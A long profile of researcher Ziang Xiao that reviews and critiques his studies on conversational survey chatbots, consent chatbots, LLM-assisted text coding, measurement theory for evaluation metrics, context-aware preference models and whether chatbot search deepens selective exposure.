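# Ziang Xiao: Career and Research in Human-Computer Interaction and AI Evaluation

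## Education at Illinois and research on interview chatbots, to 2022

Ziang Xiao is an assistant professor of computer science at Johns Hopkins University. He studies how people and AI systems interact, and how researchers should measure what language models can do. He earned a B.S. in Psychology and in Statistics and Computer Science, then a Ph.D. in Computer Science, at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, according to *Conversational Surveys*, the page for his episode of the Data Skeptic podcast. He then held a postdoctoral position at Microsoft Research Montréal, in a group that works on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics, before joining Johns Hopkins. *Ziang Xiao*, a profile by the funder Schmidt Sciences, describes his research as driven by "understanding human behavior at scale". At Illinois, this often meant looking for ways to ask hundreds of people open-ended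 questions at once and still get useful answers.

His field is human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computing systems and how those systems affect them. An HCI researcher might test whether people write fuller answers when a survey replies to them, by trying surveys with and without replies on real users.

Much of the work also depends on measurement. A construct is a quality that a test is supposed to measure but that nobody can observe directly, such as reading ability. Reliability is the degree to which a measurement is free of random error and so gives the same result when repeated. A bathroom scale that shows 60 kg, then 64, then 57 within a minute has low reliability. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the interpretation and use of a score. Suppose a school measures reading ability by counting the pages each pupil turns in ten minutes. The count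 is reliable, because two teachers would agree on it almost perfectly. But some pupils turn pages without taking anything in, so the school would be wrong to use the count to decide who needs help.

Xiao's earliest papers were about video games that train spatial skills, such as picturing an object from another side. His entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Ziang Xiao*, lists this work from 2017, with Helen Wauck, Wai-Tat Fu and others as co-authors. It includes *Cubicle* (2018), a gaming platform that adapted to the player. Also in 2018, he worked with Mingkun Gao, Karrie Karahalios and Fu on how labeling a news article's stance or credibility affects which articles readers pick and what they think of them. A 2021 paper with Kristen Vaccaro, Kevin Hamilton and Karahalios was about contestability in content moderation, which is people's ability to challenge a platform's decisions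 about their posts. Karahalios and Hari Sundaram, both at Illinois, became regular co-authors.

Xiao's work with chatbots began in 2019, when he, Fu and Michelle X. Zhou used one to interview university students about teamwork and looked at whether the answers predicted how well the students' teams performed. Zhou worked at Juji, a company in San Jose, California, whose platform lets people without programming skills build chatbots. Xiao used that platform for most of his doctoral work on interviews.

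### The survey of gamers

Open-ended questions let people say things that a survey's designer did not think of, but they are tiring to answer, and many people skip them or give very short answers. A conversational survey, in which a chatbot asks open-ended questions and follows up on the answers, might help. It might also annoy people, since it takes longer and chatbots in 2019 often misunderstood what people said.

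In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) compared a Juji chatbot with an ordinary form on Qualtrics, a widely used survey tool. They worked with a market research firm that wanted to know what gamers thought of two new game trailers. A panel company recruited American adults who played at least an hour a week and randomly assigned them to the form or the chatbot. Both asked participants, in the same words and order, to introduce themselves, name their favourite games, watch a trailer, and say what they liked and disliked about it. In all, 582 people finished, 300 on the form and 282 with the chatbot.

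The chatbot encouraged people to say more in several ways. It acknowledged answers, asked for more when an answer was thin ("Oh, go on"), and asked why the person liked a certain kind of game. If someone typed gibberish, it said it did not understand that language and suggested English. If someone had no opinion, it said it was sure they had something valuable to share. A short answer did not always trigger a prompt, because a title alone is enough to name a favourite game, but two words are too few to discuss a trailer. On average the chatbot prompted each person 2.9 times, and people added something 71% of the time. It asked 173 of the 282 people at least one follow-up question, and 89% of those questions were answered.

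To score the answers, Xiao and colleagues started from a 1975 proposal by the philosopher H. P. Grice that people in a cooperative conversation try to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. They left out truthfulness because they had no way to check it. They computed informativeness from word frequencies. Each word adds log₂(1/F) bits, where F is the word's share of modern English, so a word that makes up one in 16 words adds 4 bits and one that turns up once in 1,024 adds 10.

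The other scores needed human readers. Two researchers read 5,238 answers to the nine questions that mattered most to the firm, and gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for relevance, for clarity and for specificity. They did not know which survey an answer came from. A person's response quality index is then a sum over the nine answers:

RQI = Σ (relevance × clarity × specificity)

An answer can earn at most 8 points and a whole survey 72. The formula multiplies the scores from each scale, so a zero on any scale gives the answer a total of zero. For example, "I love it, it looks interesting" scores zero because it contains no specifics, even if it is relevant and clear.

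The chatbot came out ahead on every measure that Xiao and colleagues compared:

| Average per person | Chatbot | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness (bits) | 283.3 | 203.5 |
| Relevance (out of 18) | 15.7 | 14.1 |
| Response quality index (out of 72) | 27.3 | 21.7 |
| Words written | 90.1 | 64.0 |
| Kinds of personal detail in the self-introduction | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| Minutes spent | 24.4 | 17.9 |

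These differences are all statistically significant but moderate in size. After accounting for age, gender, education, gaming habits and time spent, the choice of survey explained about 8% of the remaining variation in the quality index. Some of the gap comes from surveys with no relevant answers, which made up 27 of the 300 forms and 7 of the 282 chats. Excluding these surveys shrinks the gap in the index from 5.6 points to about 4.1. So people seem to have cheated less with the chatbot, and those answering in good faith seem to have told it somewhat more.

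The scoring was reliable, with the two readers' agreement ranging from 0.80 to 0.99 on a statistic where 1 means perfect agreement. Its validity is harder to judge. Informativeness correlated at 0.84 with word count, and relevance at 0.92 with clarity, so the scales probably measure fewer separate constructs than there are scales. The firm was satisfied with the answers and wanted to use such chatbots again, which is some evidence of their value but does not show that higher-scoring answers led to better decisions.

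The chatbot survey took respondents six and a half minutes longer than the form, for the same reward. Fewer people accepted the invitation to the chatbot survey, 84.6% compared with 91.2% for the form. In the first few days, about 30% abandoned the chatbot survey, many of them as soon as the chat window opened, and the panel company had to rewrite its message to warn people that an AI would be asking the questions. About a third of the chatbot group gave personal information such as age or marital status, twice the share on the form, and Xiao and colleagues warned that a malicious chatbot could exploit this openness.

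However, people who started the chat were much more likely to finish it than people who started the form (54% against 24.2%). Of the 193 who left a comment at the end, 95% were positive. The completion rates complicate the comparison, though. Random assignment makes two groups alike at the outset, but about half of the chat group and three quarters of the form group dropped out before anyone scored an answer. The people who finished the form may have been unusually patient or unusually keen on the reward. Depending on which, the true effect of the chatbot could be larger or smaller than the table suggests.

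The study also could not isolate which part of the chatbot caused the effect. Xiao and colleagues compared a chatbot using all of Juji's conversation skills with a plain form, so the effect could have come from the follow-up questions, the friendly tone, or the novelty of chatting with a machine. All the respondents were gamers, and most were under 35.

Four of Xiao's six co-authors worked for the company whose product the study tested: Zhou, Changyan Chi, Wenxi Chen and Huahai Yang. The other two were Gloria Mark of the University of California, Irvine, and Q. Vera Liao, then at IBM Research. Blind scoring protects against the most obvious bias this could introduce, but not against choices made earlier, such as comparing the best available chatbot with a form that had no interactive features.

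### Active listening

Comparing two chatbots is a fairer test of whether a chatbot's conversation skills matter. In *If I Hear You Correctly*, Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2020) used this approach to study active listening, in which human interviewers show that they have understood, for instance by summarising what the other person said or naming the emotion behind it. Xiao did the work as an intern at Juji. His co-authors were again Zhou, Chen, Yang and Chi, now a consultant to the company.

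A chatbot has to identify roughly what someone means before it can summarise it, which is difficult because nobody can list in advance everything people might say about their biggest challenge in life. Xiao and colleagues started with about 4,000 old answers to each of four common interview questions. A topic model, which is software that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, sorted each set into four or five recurring themes. For the question about challenges, these included managing time, trouble with other people, and coping with change. The software then picked out the most and least typical answers for each theme, and a person corrected its mistakes. The team used these examples to train classifiers, small programs that estimate how likely a new answer is to belong to a theme.

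In the live interview, the chatbot used the classifiers' scores to choose its replies. If an answer looked relevant and at least one theme scored above a threshold, the chatbot picked at random from replies written for the best-scoring theme. If no theme scored high enough, it gave a default reply. For example, one person wrote that the main challenge would be starting a new job and learning new ways of doing things. The classifier for coping with change scores highest on this answer, and one possible reply begins "Coping with changes is always hard".

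The test randomly assigned 206 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to one of two chatbots that asked the same questions. The chatbot with active listening interviewed 108 of them, and the standard Juji chatbot interviewed 98. The active listener did better on all seven measures. Its interviews averaged 21.3 out of a possible 32 on the quality index, compared with 16.8 for the standard chatbot. People who talked to it wrote about 126 words, compared with 101, stayed a minute and a half longer, and rated the conversation 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2. Active listening explained about 12% of the remaining variation in answer quality, a larger share than the whole chatbot had explained in the gamer survey, though the comparison is loose because the questions and the people were different. Novelty is a much weaker explanation for the gap in this test,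 since both groups were chatting with a bot.

The active listener failed surprisingly often to recognise what people meant. On the question about challenges, its classifiers caught on average only 36% of the answers that belonged to a theme. Their training data came mostly from students, whereas the people on Mechanical Turk wanted to talk about money. A modest number of relevant replies may be enough to make people feel heard, or any warm and slightly varied reply may have the same effect, whether or not the chatbot understood the answer. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it had no version of the chatbot that gave the same friendly replies at random. Xiao and colleagues also acknowledged that they did not test the listening techniques one by one. Some participants found the replies vague, and one was annoyed when the chatbot asked about hobbies that he had already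 described while introducing himself.

A further limit, which mattered more for later work, was that the chatbot could react to an answer but could not generate a new question from it. *Interview AI-ssistant* (2025), a paper on AI help for human interviewers, criticizes that whole generation of interview chatbots, citing Xiao's among them, for typically depending on scripted questions. This makes them unsuitable for semi-structured interviews, where the interviewer follows up on whatever is interesting. Xiao and his co-authors had identified the same gap in 2020. By 2022 he was working on it with Yubin Ge, Karahalios, Sundaram and others, and dblp lists their paper on generating follow-up questions for conversational surveys.

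### Informed consent

Survey participants must first agree to take part, which online usually means scrolling past a long form. Xiao used the chatbot to address this problem in a study published in 2023, after he had left Illinois, with three Illinois co-authors, Tiffany Wenting Li, Karahalios and Sundaram. None of them worked for Juji, though the chatbot still ran on its platform.

In *Inform the uninformed*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) built a chatbot called Rumi that behaved like a research assistant in a laboratory. It went through the consent form section by section, using the exact words of the written version, and took questions along the way. Its answers came from a database of more than 200 question-and-answer pairs, partly drawn from a pilot in which 54 people asked as many questions as they could think of. The team used GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, to produce other wordings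 of the questions and answers, and checked them all by hand. They did not let a language model answer participants directly because it might have made something up, and a false answer can lead people to accept risks they do not know about.

Half of the experiment's 238 participants used Rumi and half used a form. To test how closely people read, the team planted two odd phrases in the text, one about an orange cat and one about a blue background, and later asked which colours they remembered. Only 26 participants got both colours. Rumi's group averaged 0.76 out of 2 on this task, compared with 0.51 for the form group, and answered 61% of the comprehension questions correctly, compared with 46%. They also trusted the researcher more (5.6 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale) and were more likely to see the relationship as a partnership.

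After consenting, all participants answered a survey about problematic social media use. Both groups took the same form-like survey, without Rumi, but the Rumi group's answers to the open-ended questions scored 5.4 on a quality index, against 4.2 for the other group. Xiao and colleagues suspected that the chatbot had reduced the power gap between researcher and participant, and that people who feel more like partners make more effort. A statistical model of the possible pathways was consistent with this explanation and did not clearly support the alternative, that people answered better because they had understood the consent form better. The researchers called the analysis exploratory and did not claim to have shown cause and effect.

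The paper's results do not support the claim in its abstract that the chatbot promoted participants' feelings of agency, meaning their sense of being in control. The agency score was 5.15 with Rumi and 5.04 with the form, and the authors acknowledge in the body of the paper that this difference was not statistically significant.

The biggest difficulty in interpreting the other results is that people spent an average of 7.75 minutes with Rumi and 1.24 minutes on the form. Some of the improvement in recall and comprehension may come from slowing people down, which a form could do more cheaply by showing one section at a time and keeping the button locked for a while. But only the chatbot could take questions, and participants asked 449, more than half of them about the study itself. Rumi answered about 86%. Participants who used Rumi were no less satisfied with the time and effort than those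 who used the form. The researchers paid the Rumi group a bonus for the extra minutes, so any study that adopts the method has to budget for that. More people also dropped out before finishing the consent process with Rumi (18) than with the form (8). Some of them may have read carefully and decided against taking part, which is a success for a consent process, but the analysis has no way to count it as one.

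## Microsoft Research Montréal and the work with Q. Vera Liao, 2022 to 2023

Xiao was a postdoc in the Fairness, Accountability, Transparency and Ethics (FATE) group at Microsoft Research Montréal from roughly 2022 to 2023. His listed affiliation on a March 2023 conference paper is Microsoft Research. Data Skeptic introduced him as a postdoc who was also a research assistant professor at Johns Hopkins and would start there as an assistant professor in 2024.

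His main collaborator in Montréal was Q. Vera Liao, a principal researcher in the same group. She is also an HCI researcher and works mostly on responsible AI and on explainable AI, which helps people understand why a system produced a given output. Like Xiao, she has a doctorate from Illinois. Her adviser was Wai-Tat Fu, who co-wrote Xiao's papers on spatial games. Her dissertation, *Designing technologies for exposure to diverse opinions* (Liao, 2016), studied selective exposure, the tendency of people to seek out information that agrees with their existing beliefs. In 2025 she moved to the University of Michigan as an associate professor of computer science and engineering (Michigan Engineering, 2025).

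Xiao and Liao first published together in 2019, on the survey of gamers. dblp lists four more joint papers for 2023. One is about a chatbot that draws on experts to give health information. This section covers the other three, which are about labelling text with a language model, judging metrics, and the purpose of model evaluation. After Xiao left Montréal, they kept working together on experiments with AI search, a method for designing benchmarks, and a series of workshops about evaluating and auditing language models.

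Xiao also worked with Microsoft colleagues on projects without Liao. One of them, *ByteSized32* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2023), had GPT-4 write small text-based games as computer programs. The games ran 28% of the time, and 58% of the time when GPT-4 could retry with feedback on its errors.

### Labelling text with GPT-3

Xiao's surveys produced a lot of text that somebody had to read and score by hand. In *Supporting Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-3 could take over some of this kind of work, specifically deductive coding, in which researchers sort texts into categories they have already defined in a codebook.

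The texts were 668 questions that children had asked in French. Psychologists had already sorted them by complexity and by sentence structure. The complexity labels separated questions about a simple fact, such as "How big is a dinosaur?", from questions that needed an explanation, such as "Why were dinosaurs so big?" Sentence structure had four categories, based on features such as whether the question word came at the start or in the middle. Nobody had published the questions or the codebook online, so GPT-3 could not have learned the psychologists' labels in training.

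Xiao and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-3's agreement with the experts was 0.61 on complexity and 0.38 on structure, compared with 0.88 and 0.90 between two experts using the same codebook. GPT-3 did best when the prompt followed the codebook's layout, with each category's name, description and examples. Adding one example per category helped a lot, but going from one to five made little difference.

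It is hard to tell why structure was so much harder than complexity. The structure task had more categories, was about grammar instead of meaning, and used the original French, whereas GPT-3 had first translated the questions into English for the complexity task. Xiao and colleagues called the study preliminary and did not analyse the errors in detail.

These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Two months later, Chew, Bollenbacher and Wenger (2023), in *LLM-Assisted Content Analysis*, found that the newer GPT-3.5 could often match the agreement between human coders. However, a model can be consistent and still apply a codebook differently from the people who wrote it. In *When Qualitative Research Meets Large Language Model* (2024), GPT-4 coded the same 200 entries three times with an agreement of 0.87 between runs, but when GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 joined two human coders, agreement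 among the three was only about 0.4. GPT-3 also needed people to write the codebook. By 2026, Xiao had co-authored *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, which presents a system that writes its own.

### MetricEval

Agreement with experts is a good sign only if the experts' labels are sound. The same problem affects metrics for scoring summaries, translations and other generated text. Researchers usually test a new metric by checking whether it correlates with human ratings, but those ratings are often inconsistent.

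*Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents MetricEval, a framework based on measurement theory, the concepts and statistics that test designers use to judge reliability and validity. Susu Zhang of the University of Illinois contributed equally with Xiao, and the other authors were Vivian Lai of Visa Research and Liao. The paper compares a benchmark to an exam, the language models to students, and the metric to the marking scheme.

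The framework starts from an equation that psychologists have used for over a century:

X = T + E

X is the score a model gets, T is its true score, and E is random error, which averages out to zero and has nothing to do with T. The reliability coefficient is the share of the variation in scores, across models, that comes from real differences between them:

reliability = σ²_T / σ²_X = 1 − σ²_E / σ²_X

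Here σ² means variance, a measure of spread. If the scores of a group of models have a variance of 10, and random error accounts for 1 of that, the reliability is 0.9. By convention, anything above 0.9 is good.

Nobody can observe T or E directly, so MetricEval estimates reliability in two ways. The first is stability, which researchers measure by running the metric twice on the same outputs and correlating the two sets of scores across models. The true scores are the same both times and the errors are unrelated, so the only variation the two sets share is σ²_T. The correlation is therefore σ²_T / σ²_X, which is the reliability coefficient. A metric that counts matching words is perfectly stable because it always gives the same result, but one that uses a language model to grade outputs may not be.

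The other estimate is consistency, which is about whether the results depend on which articles happen to be in the benchmark. Its formula is Cronbach's alpha. For a benchmark with J articles,

α = J/(J − 1) × (1 − Σσ²_j / σ²_X)

where σ²_j is the variance of the models' scores on article j, and σ²_X is the variance of their total scores. Suppose there are two articles, each with a variance of 1. If doing well on one has nothing to do with doing well on the other, the totals have a variance of 2 and alpha is 0. If the scores on the two articles correlate at 0.5, the totals have a variance of 3 and alpha is 2 × (1 − 2/3), or about 0.67. Under the theory's assumptions, alpha never exceeds the true reliability, and a larger benchmark usually raises it.

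A reliable metric can still measure the wrong thing, so MetricEval also covers validity. Concurrent validity is how well a metric correlates with a measure that people already trust, which matters when a cheap metric is meant to replace expert ratings. Noise limits this correlation to at most the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. For example, if a metric has a reliability of 0.64 and the ratings have a reliability of 0.81, their correlation cannot exceed 0.72, even if they measure exactly the same thing.

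A score has construct validity if it reflects the quality it is meant to measure. Two measures of coherence should agree with each other, and agree less with a measure of something else. Researchers can also use factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities behind many scores, to check whether the scores reflect as many separate qualities as the theory predicts.

### What the case study found

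Xiao and colleagues tried out the framework on SummEval, a public dataset of 1,700 summaries. Each of 17 models had summarised the same 100 news articles, and three experts had rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, relevance, fluency and factual consistency. The team ran 16 types of automatic metric on the summaries.

Most metrics were very stable. The main exception was G-Eval, which prompts GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to grade a text. It was less stable with GPT-3.5 than with GPT-4, and some metrics that relied on a language model fell below 0.9. ROUGE, which counts the word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary, became less consistent as the sequences got longer. Xiao and colleagues suggested averaging several runs to address the instability and using more articles to address the inconsistency.

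The framework also gives a margin of error for a model's score, σ_X × √(1 − reliability). METEOR, a metric that matches words while allowing for synonyms and different endings, had a standard deviation of .38 across the 17 models and a consistency of .966. Its margin of error is therefore .38 × √(1 − .966), or about .07. The team had rescaled the scores, so these are not ordinary METEOR points. They concluded that a difference of less than .07 between two models would be of limited interest.

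That threshold is too lenient, because .07 is the error of one model's score, and a comparison involves two. If the errors are independent, the error of the difference is √2 times larger, or about .10. Two equally good models would then differ by more than .07 about half the time, assuming the errors follow a bell curve. To meet the usual 95% standard, the gap would have to be about .19. The required gap could be smaller if the two models tend to make errors on the same articles.

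The experts' ratings had problems too. The same expert's scores for coherence and relevance correlated at .65 to .71, almost as high as the agreement between different experts on coherence (.69 to .81). A factor analysis with four separate qualities fitted the data well, but coherence and relevance correlated at .86. Xiao and colleagues took this as a sign that the experts had partly conflated the two. But models that write coherent summaries may also be better at picking out what matters, in which case the experts may have rated both qualities correctly. One remedy the team proposed, checking whether the qualities can be distinguished on the test set, would help to settle this.

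G-Eval separated the qualities less well. The GPT-4 version of its coherence metric correlated at .65 with the experts' coherence ratings, but at .75 with their ratings of both fluency and relevance. These figures use Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Seventeen models make 136 pairs, so a tau of .65 means the rankings agree on about 112 pairs, and .75 means about 119. A difference of seven pairs is weak evidence. The stronger evidence is that G-Eval's own coherence and relevance scores correlated at .90, compared with .69 for the experts' combined ratings. GPT-4 seems to have graded something like overall quality, whichever quality the prompt named.

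Using only 17 models affects the reliability figures as well. Reliability depends on how much the models differ, so a metric that easily separates a mixed group of older models may fail to separate several strong ones, even if its margin of error stays the same. Xiao and colleagues stressed that the results apply to one dataset of news articles, and that they had to assume the rest of the benchmark was sound. They also did not test predictive validity, which here would mean whether summaries with higher scores are more useful to people in practice. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, so the findings about G-Eval describe AI graders in 2023. Anyone can still apply the formulas to a newer grader, because they do not depend on the model.

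### The socio-technical gap

In their June 2023 position paper, *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap*, Liao and Xiao consider whether a score means anything for the people who use a model. They start from the HCI researcher Mark Ackerman, who argued in 2000 that there will always be a gap between what people need from a technology and what it can do, because human activity is flexible and depends on context, whereas computers need fixed rules. He thought HCI researchers should study the gap and look for partial solutions, while being open about what those solutions leave out.

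Liao and Xiao argue that this gap matters more now that companies build many different products on the same few language models. If a model works poorly for some uses, the problem spreads to every product that relies on it. Someone choosing a model for a product needs to know whether it will work for their users, and they can't learn much about that from an average score over 200 academic tasks. Liao and Xiao therefore want evaluation to begin with research into how people use models and what they need from them.

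Liao and Xiao judge evaluation methods by two kinds of realism. Context realism is how closely a test resembles the situation in which people will use the model. Human requirement realism is how well the test captures what people need in that situation. They give the example of a tool that summarises old emails and chats to help someone write their next message. Its users might need a summary that covers the important points, is easy to understand, and helps them decide what to write.

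A standard benchmark compares the model's summary with one written by a person, such as a journalist or a paid annotator. This takes few resources but is low in both kinds of realism. HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, does better because it labels each test with a scenario and uses several metrics. Liao and Xiao praise it, but object that its scenarios come from the tasks researchers already study, and that its metrics should come from what people need in each use. Human raters can judge more qualities than an automatic metric can, but a rater who does not know why someone wants the summary cannot tell whether it will help that person reply. Giving raters a short description of the situation might partly fix this. The most realistic option is a field study, in which people use the tool for their own messages. Simulated users could be a compromise if researchers check them against real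 users' behaviour.

Field studies take time, money and trained staff, and they ask a lot of the participants, so a team comparing dozens of versions of a model cannot run one for each. Liao and Xiao accept this, and say that methods needing fewer resources are fine for early work, such as a first academic paper on a new algorithm. But they think it would be irresponsible for an organization to release a model widely after using only those methods. They also propose using the results of field studies to improve the less demanding methods. For example, a field study can establish what users of a message summariser need, researchers can use the results to write better instructions for raters, and the ratings can then help them build and check an automatic metric.

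This is a good answer for a single product, but it is less convincing for a general-purpose model, which people may use in thousands of ways. Liao and Xiao leave open which uses to study, how broadly to define each one, and how to weigh the costs against the benefits. Realism can have other disadvantages, since a study in a real workplace is harder to control and repeat.

In a later version of the paper, Liao and Xiao respond to another objection, that evaluation could focus on general abilities such as reasoning, as IQ tests do for people. They reply that the designers of standardized tests spent decades checking whether scores predict how people do in later life, and that model evaluation needs similar evidence. This is a fair point about many benchmarks, but a general test might still pass such a check. If scores on a reasoning benchmark predicted how useful a model is across many jobs,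 researchers would have less need to study each job separately. The paper has no experiments, so it cannot show how often that happens, or whether evaluations based on specific uses lead to better choices of model.

Xiao and Liao presented these ideas to language technology researchers in a 2024 conference tutorial, *Human-Centered Evaluation of Language Technologies*, which they taught with Su Lin Blodgett and Jackie Chi Kit Cheung.

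### Preferences that depend on context

Context also matters when developers train a model on people's preferences. They usually show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, then train a reward model to predict their choices. But people agree with each other only about 65% of the time, partly because the better answer often depends on who is asking. For example, a doctor and a patient may need different answers to the same medical question.

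Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, split the problem into two steps: work out the context, then judge the answers in that context. Xiao had moved to Johns Hopkins by then, but two of his co-authors, Nicolas Le Roux and Alessandro Sordoni, were at Microsoft Research. The first author, Silviu Pitis, had ties to both Microsoft and the University of Toronto. They showed that the error in judging how much better one answer is than another has an upper limit:

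error ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

Δ is the true difference in quality between the two answers. A hat marks an estimate, so c is the real context and ĉ is the model's estimate of it. The first term is the model's error when it is given the real context. The second is how much its judgment shifts because its estimate of the context is wrong. A model that judges well in any given context therefore needs only an accurate estimate of the context.

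To test the judging step, the team used GPT-4 Turbo to write more than 20,000 examples in which the better answer flips when the context changes. In one, a user wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer is better if the essay should use facts about nutrition and history, and the other if it should be about the economics of the food industry. Without the context, a model can only guess and will be right half the time.

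GPT-4 Turbo chose correctly 90% of the time when the context was a one-sentence criterion, and 75% when it was a description of the user's situation. A much smaller model that the team trained on their own examples scored 98% and 96%, though the test examples came from the same source as its training data. On a dataset that other researchers had built, the smaller model scored 79% and GPT-4 Turbo scored 64%.

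The gains were much smaller on real conversations. The team took 1,000 choices that users made on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and had GPT-4 suggest a likely context for each. These contexts raised the trained model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. Accuracy reached 91% when GPT-4 could see which answer the user had picked before describing the context, but such a description may reveal the user's choice. So on real data, working out the context seems to be the harder step.

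Models also sometimes failed to follow the context. In one test, the team told them to give bad answers higher ratings. GPT-4 Turbo normally agreed with the Chatbot Arena users 72% of the time. Reversing every verdict would have lowered its agreement to 28%, but it fell only to 39%. The trained model's agreement fell from 77% to 52%, when a full reversal would have lowered it to 23%.

User profiles gave a more encouraging result. When GPT-4 Turbo inferred a profile from 32 of a simulated user's choices, the trained model's accuracy rose from 53% to 76%, close to the 80% it reached with the real profile. Pitis and colleagues cautioned that their examples were synthetic, mostly in English, and limited to a single exchange. The models they tested were from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may follow context more closely. Pitis was due to join Liao's department in fall 2026, according to the University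 of Michigan's *CSE welcomes six new faculty*.

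## Appointment at Johns Hopkins and studies of AI search, 2023 to 2025

While still at Microsoft, Xiao held the research post at Johns Hopkins mentioned on Data Skeptic, which is why the October 2023 MetricEval paper lists Johns Hopkins as his affiliation. He became an assistant professor there in 2024 and taught a course on conversational user interfaces that spring.

His first major project there was with Nikhil Sharma, whose Hugging Face profile links him to the university's Center for Language and Speech Processing. Sharma was the first author of two papers on what happens when people search for information with a language model instead of an ordinary search engine.

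### The echo chamber experiments

In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) ran two online experiments on whether chatbots increase selective exposure, in which people avoid views they dislike. Search engine users can do this through what they type and which links they open. A chatbot that summarises several articles removes the choice of links, so it might expose people to more views. But people may also voice their opinions more freely in a chat, and so ask more one-sided questions. *Generative Echo Chamber?* won a best paper award at CHI, a large HCI conference.

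The first experiment had 115 American participants. Each got one of three questions: whether the government should provide universal health care, fund sanctuary cities (which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement), or make student debt easier to escape. Participants rated their attitude on a six-point scale with no middle option, so everyone had to take a side. They then made at least three searches and wrote a short essay. The researchers randomly assigned 40 people to use a search engine, 38 to use a chatbot, and 37 to use the same chatbot with links to its sources.

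All three systems drew on the same 47 documents per topic, 18 in favour, 20 against and 9 neutral. The search engine listed matching documents by title, with the first 200 characters of each. The chatbot found relevant passages and passed them to GPT-4, which wrote an answer under instructions to stay neutral.

The main measure of selective exposure was confirmatory querying:

confirmatory querying = (queries favouring one's own view − queries favouring the other side) / all queries

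For example, if someone who supports funding sanctuary cities asks about the benefits, that query favours their own view. A person with three such queries and two that favour the other side scores 20%. Two researchers sorted the queries without knowing which system each came from, and their agreement on a sample was 0.91 (Cohen's kappa).

To measure changes in opinion, the team asked participants to rate their attitude again and scored the sentences of each essay the same way as the queries. Participants also read two new articles, one on each side, and rated how much they agreed with each, how much they trusted it and how extreme it was. The team then subtracted the rating of the opposing article from the rating of the article on the participant's own side.

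The second experiment added 148 people and two slanted chatbots. To make one chatbot agree with the participant, the team limited its searches to neutral documents and those on the participant's side, and instructed GPT-4 to lean the same way. The other took the opposite side. For a neutral comparison, the team reused the 75 chatbot users from the first experiment.

Press reports gave the number of participants as 272, which matches the 124 people who started the first experiment plus the 148 who joined for the second. Nine of them did not finish or failed an attention check, so the results cover 263 people.

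| Average per person | Search engine | Neutral chatbot | Agreeing chatbot | Opposing chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory querying | 1.5% | 15.6% | 42.9% | 12.3% |
| Shift towards own side (six-point scale) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Essay's lean towards own side | 35.4% | 34.8% | 51.7% | 15.6% |
| Gap in agreement with the two articles | 0.80 | 1.84 | 2.44 | 1.51 |
| Gap in trust | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.24 | 0.93 |
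| Gap in perceived extremeness | −0.53 | −1.09 | −1.63 | −1.03 |

The neutral column combines results for the chatbots with and without links, because the links made almost no difference. People clicked fewer than one link per session.

Even with the neutral chatbot, people asked a larger share of one-sided questions than with the search engine. The difference was 0.76 standard deviations without links and 0.60 with them, which is conventionally considered medium to large. It is small in absolute terms, because chatbot users asked about 3.5 questions each, so 14 percentage points is roughly half a question per person. Their attitudes did not change, and their essays were no more one-sided. The best evidence that the chatbot polarised people is the gap in agreement with the two articles, which was more than twice as large as in the search engine group. However, nobody rated any articles before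 searching, and with about 40 people per system, some of that gap could have been there from the start.

The comparison of queries also leaves out clicks, the main way search engine users can be selective. On average, they opened 4.5 articles on their own side and 3.3 on the other. Applying the same formula to those clicks gives a lean of about 15%, almost the same as the lean in chatbot users' questions. So the chatbot may have moved some of people's selectivity from clicks to questions without increasing it. Chatbot users were also selective in their reading, spending 117 seconds on answers that matched their views and 79 on answers that did not. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that they could not properly compare these habits across the two kinds of search.

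The agreeing chatbot had a much larger effect on the questions people asked, nearly tripling confirmatory querying. They may have been following the chatbot's lead, as people do in conversation with someone who shares their views. One participant typed "Yeah, give me that information please" before asking for arguments in favour of sanctuary cities.

Only one of the five measures of opinion, the gap in agreement, differed significantly between the agreeing and neutral chatbots (p < 0.05), although Sharma and colleagues also concluded that the agreeing chatbot polarised people significantly more on every measure. The other four differences fell just short of significance. The neutral group came from the earlier experiment, so this comparison lacks the safeguard of random assignment. Participants were randomly assigned to the two slanted chatbots, whose users differed clearly in their questions,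 essays and agreement with the articles.

The opposing chatbot did not lead people to ask more balanced questions or change their attitudes. Their essays were less one-sided, perhaps because they wrote up what they had just read, though this result was borderline (p = 0.05). Sharma and colleagues suggested gentler methods, such as a chatbot that points out when someone's questions are one-sided and proposes others, or one that acknowledges common ground before presenting an opposing view.

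### Xiao's statements to the press

In *AI echo chambers* (2024), a dpa news agency report in The Star, Xiao said that people who read an AI-written summary "think they’re getting unbiased, fact-based answers". The second experiment is consistent with this. On a scale where 3 means unbiased, participants rated the agreeing chatbot 3.28 and the neutral one 3.05, a difference that was not statistically significant. They were better at noticing a slant against their own views, and rated the opposing chatbot 2.64.

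Xiao also said that a chatbot's answers mirror the user's own leanings, even when nobody designed it to be biased. The experiments support only part of this claim. They show that people put their leanings into their questions, which may well produce leading answers, but the team did not report how far the neutral chatbot's answers leaned. The essays suggest that the answers did not lean much, and Sharma and colleagues thought the neutral systems had still given fairly balanced information. In the second experiment, the answers matched people's views because the researchers had set them up to. The Star went further and reported that platforms limit what they share depending on who is asking, but the experiments did not test any commercial platform.

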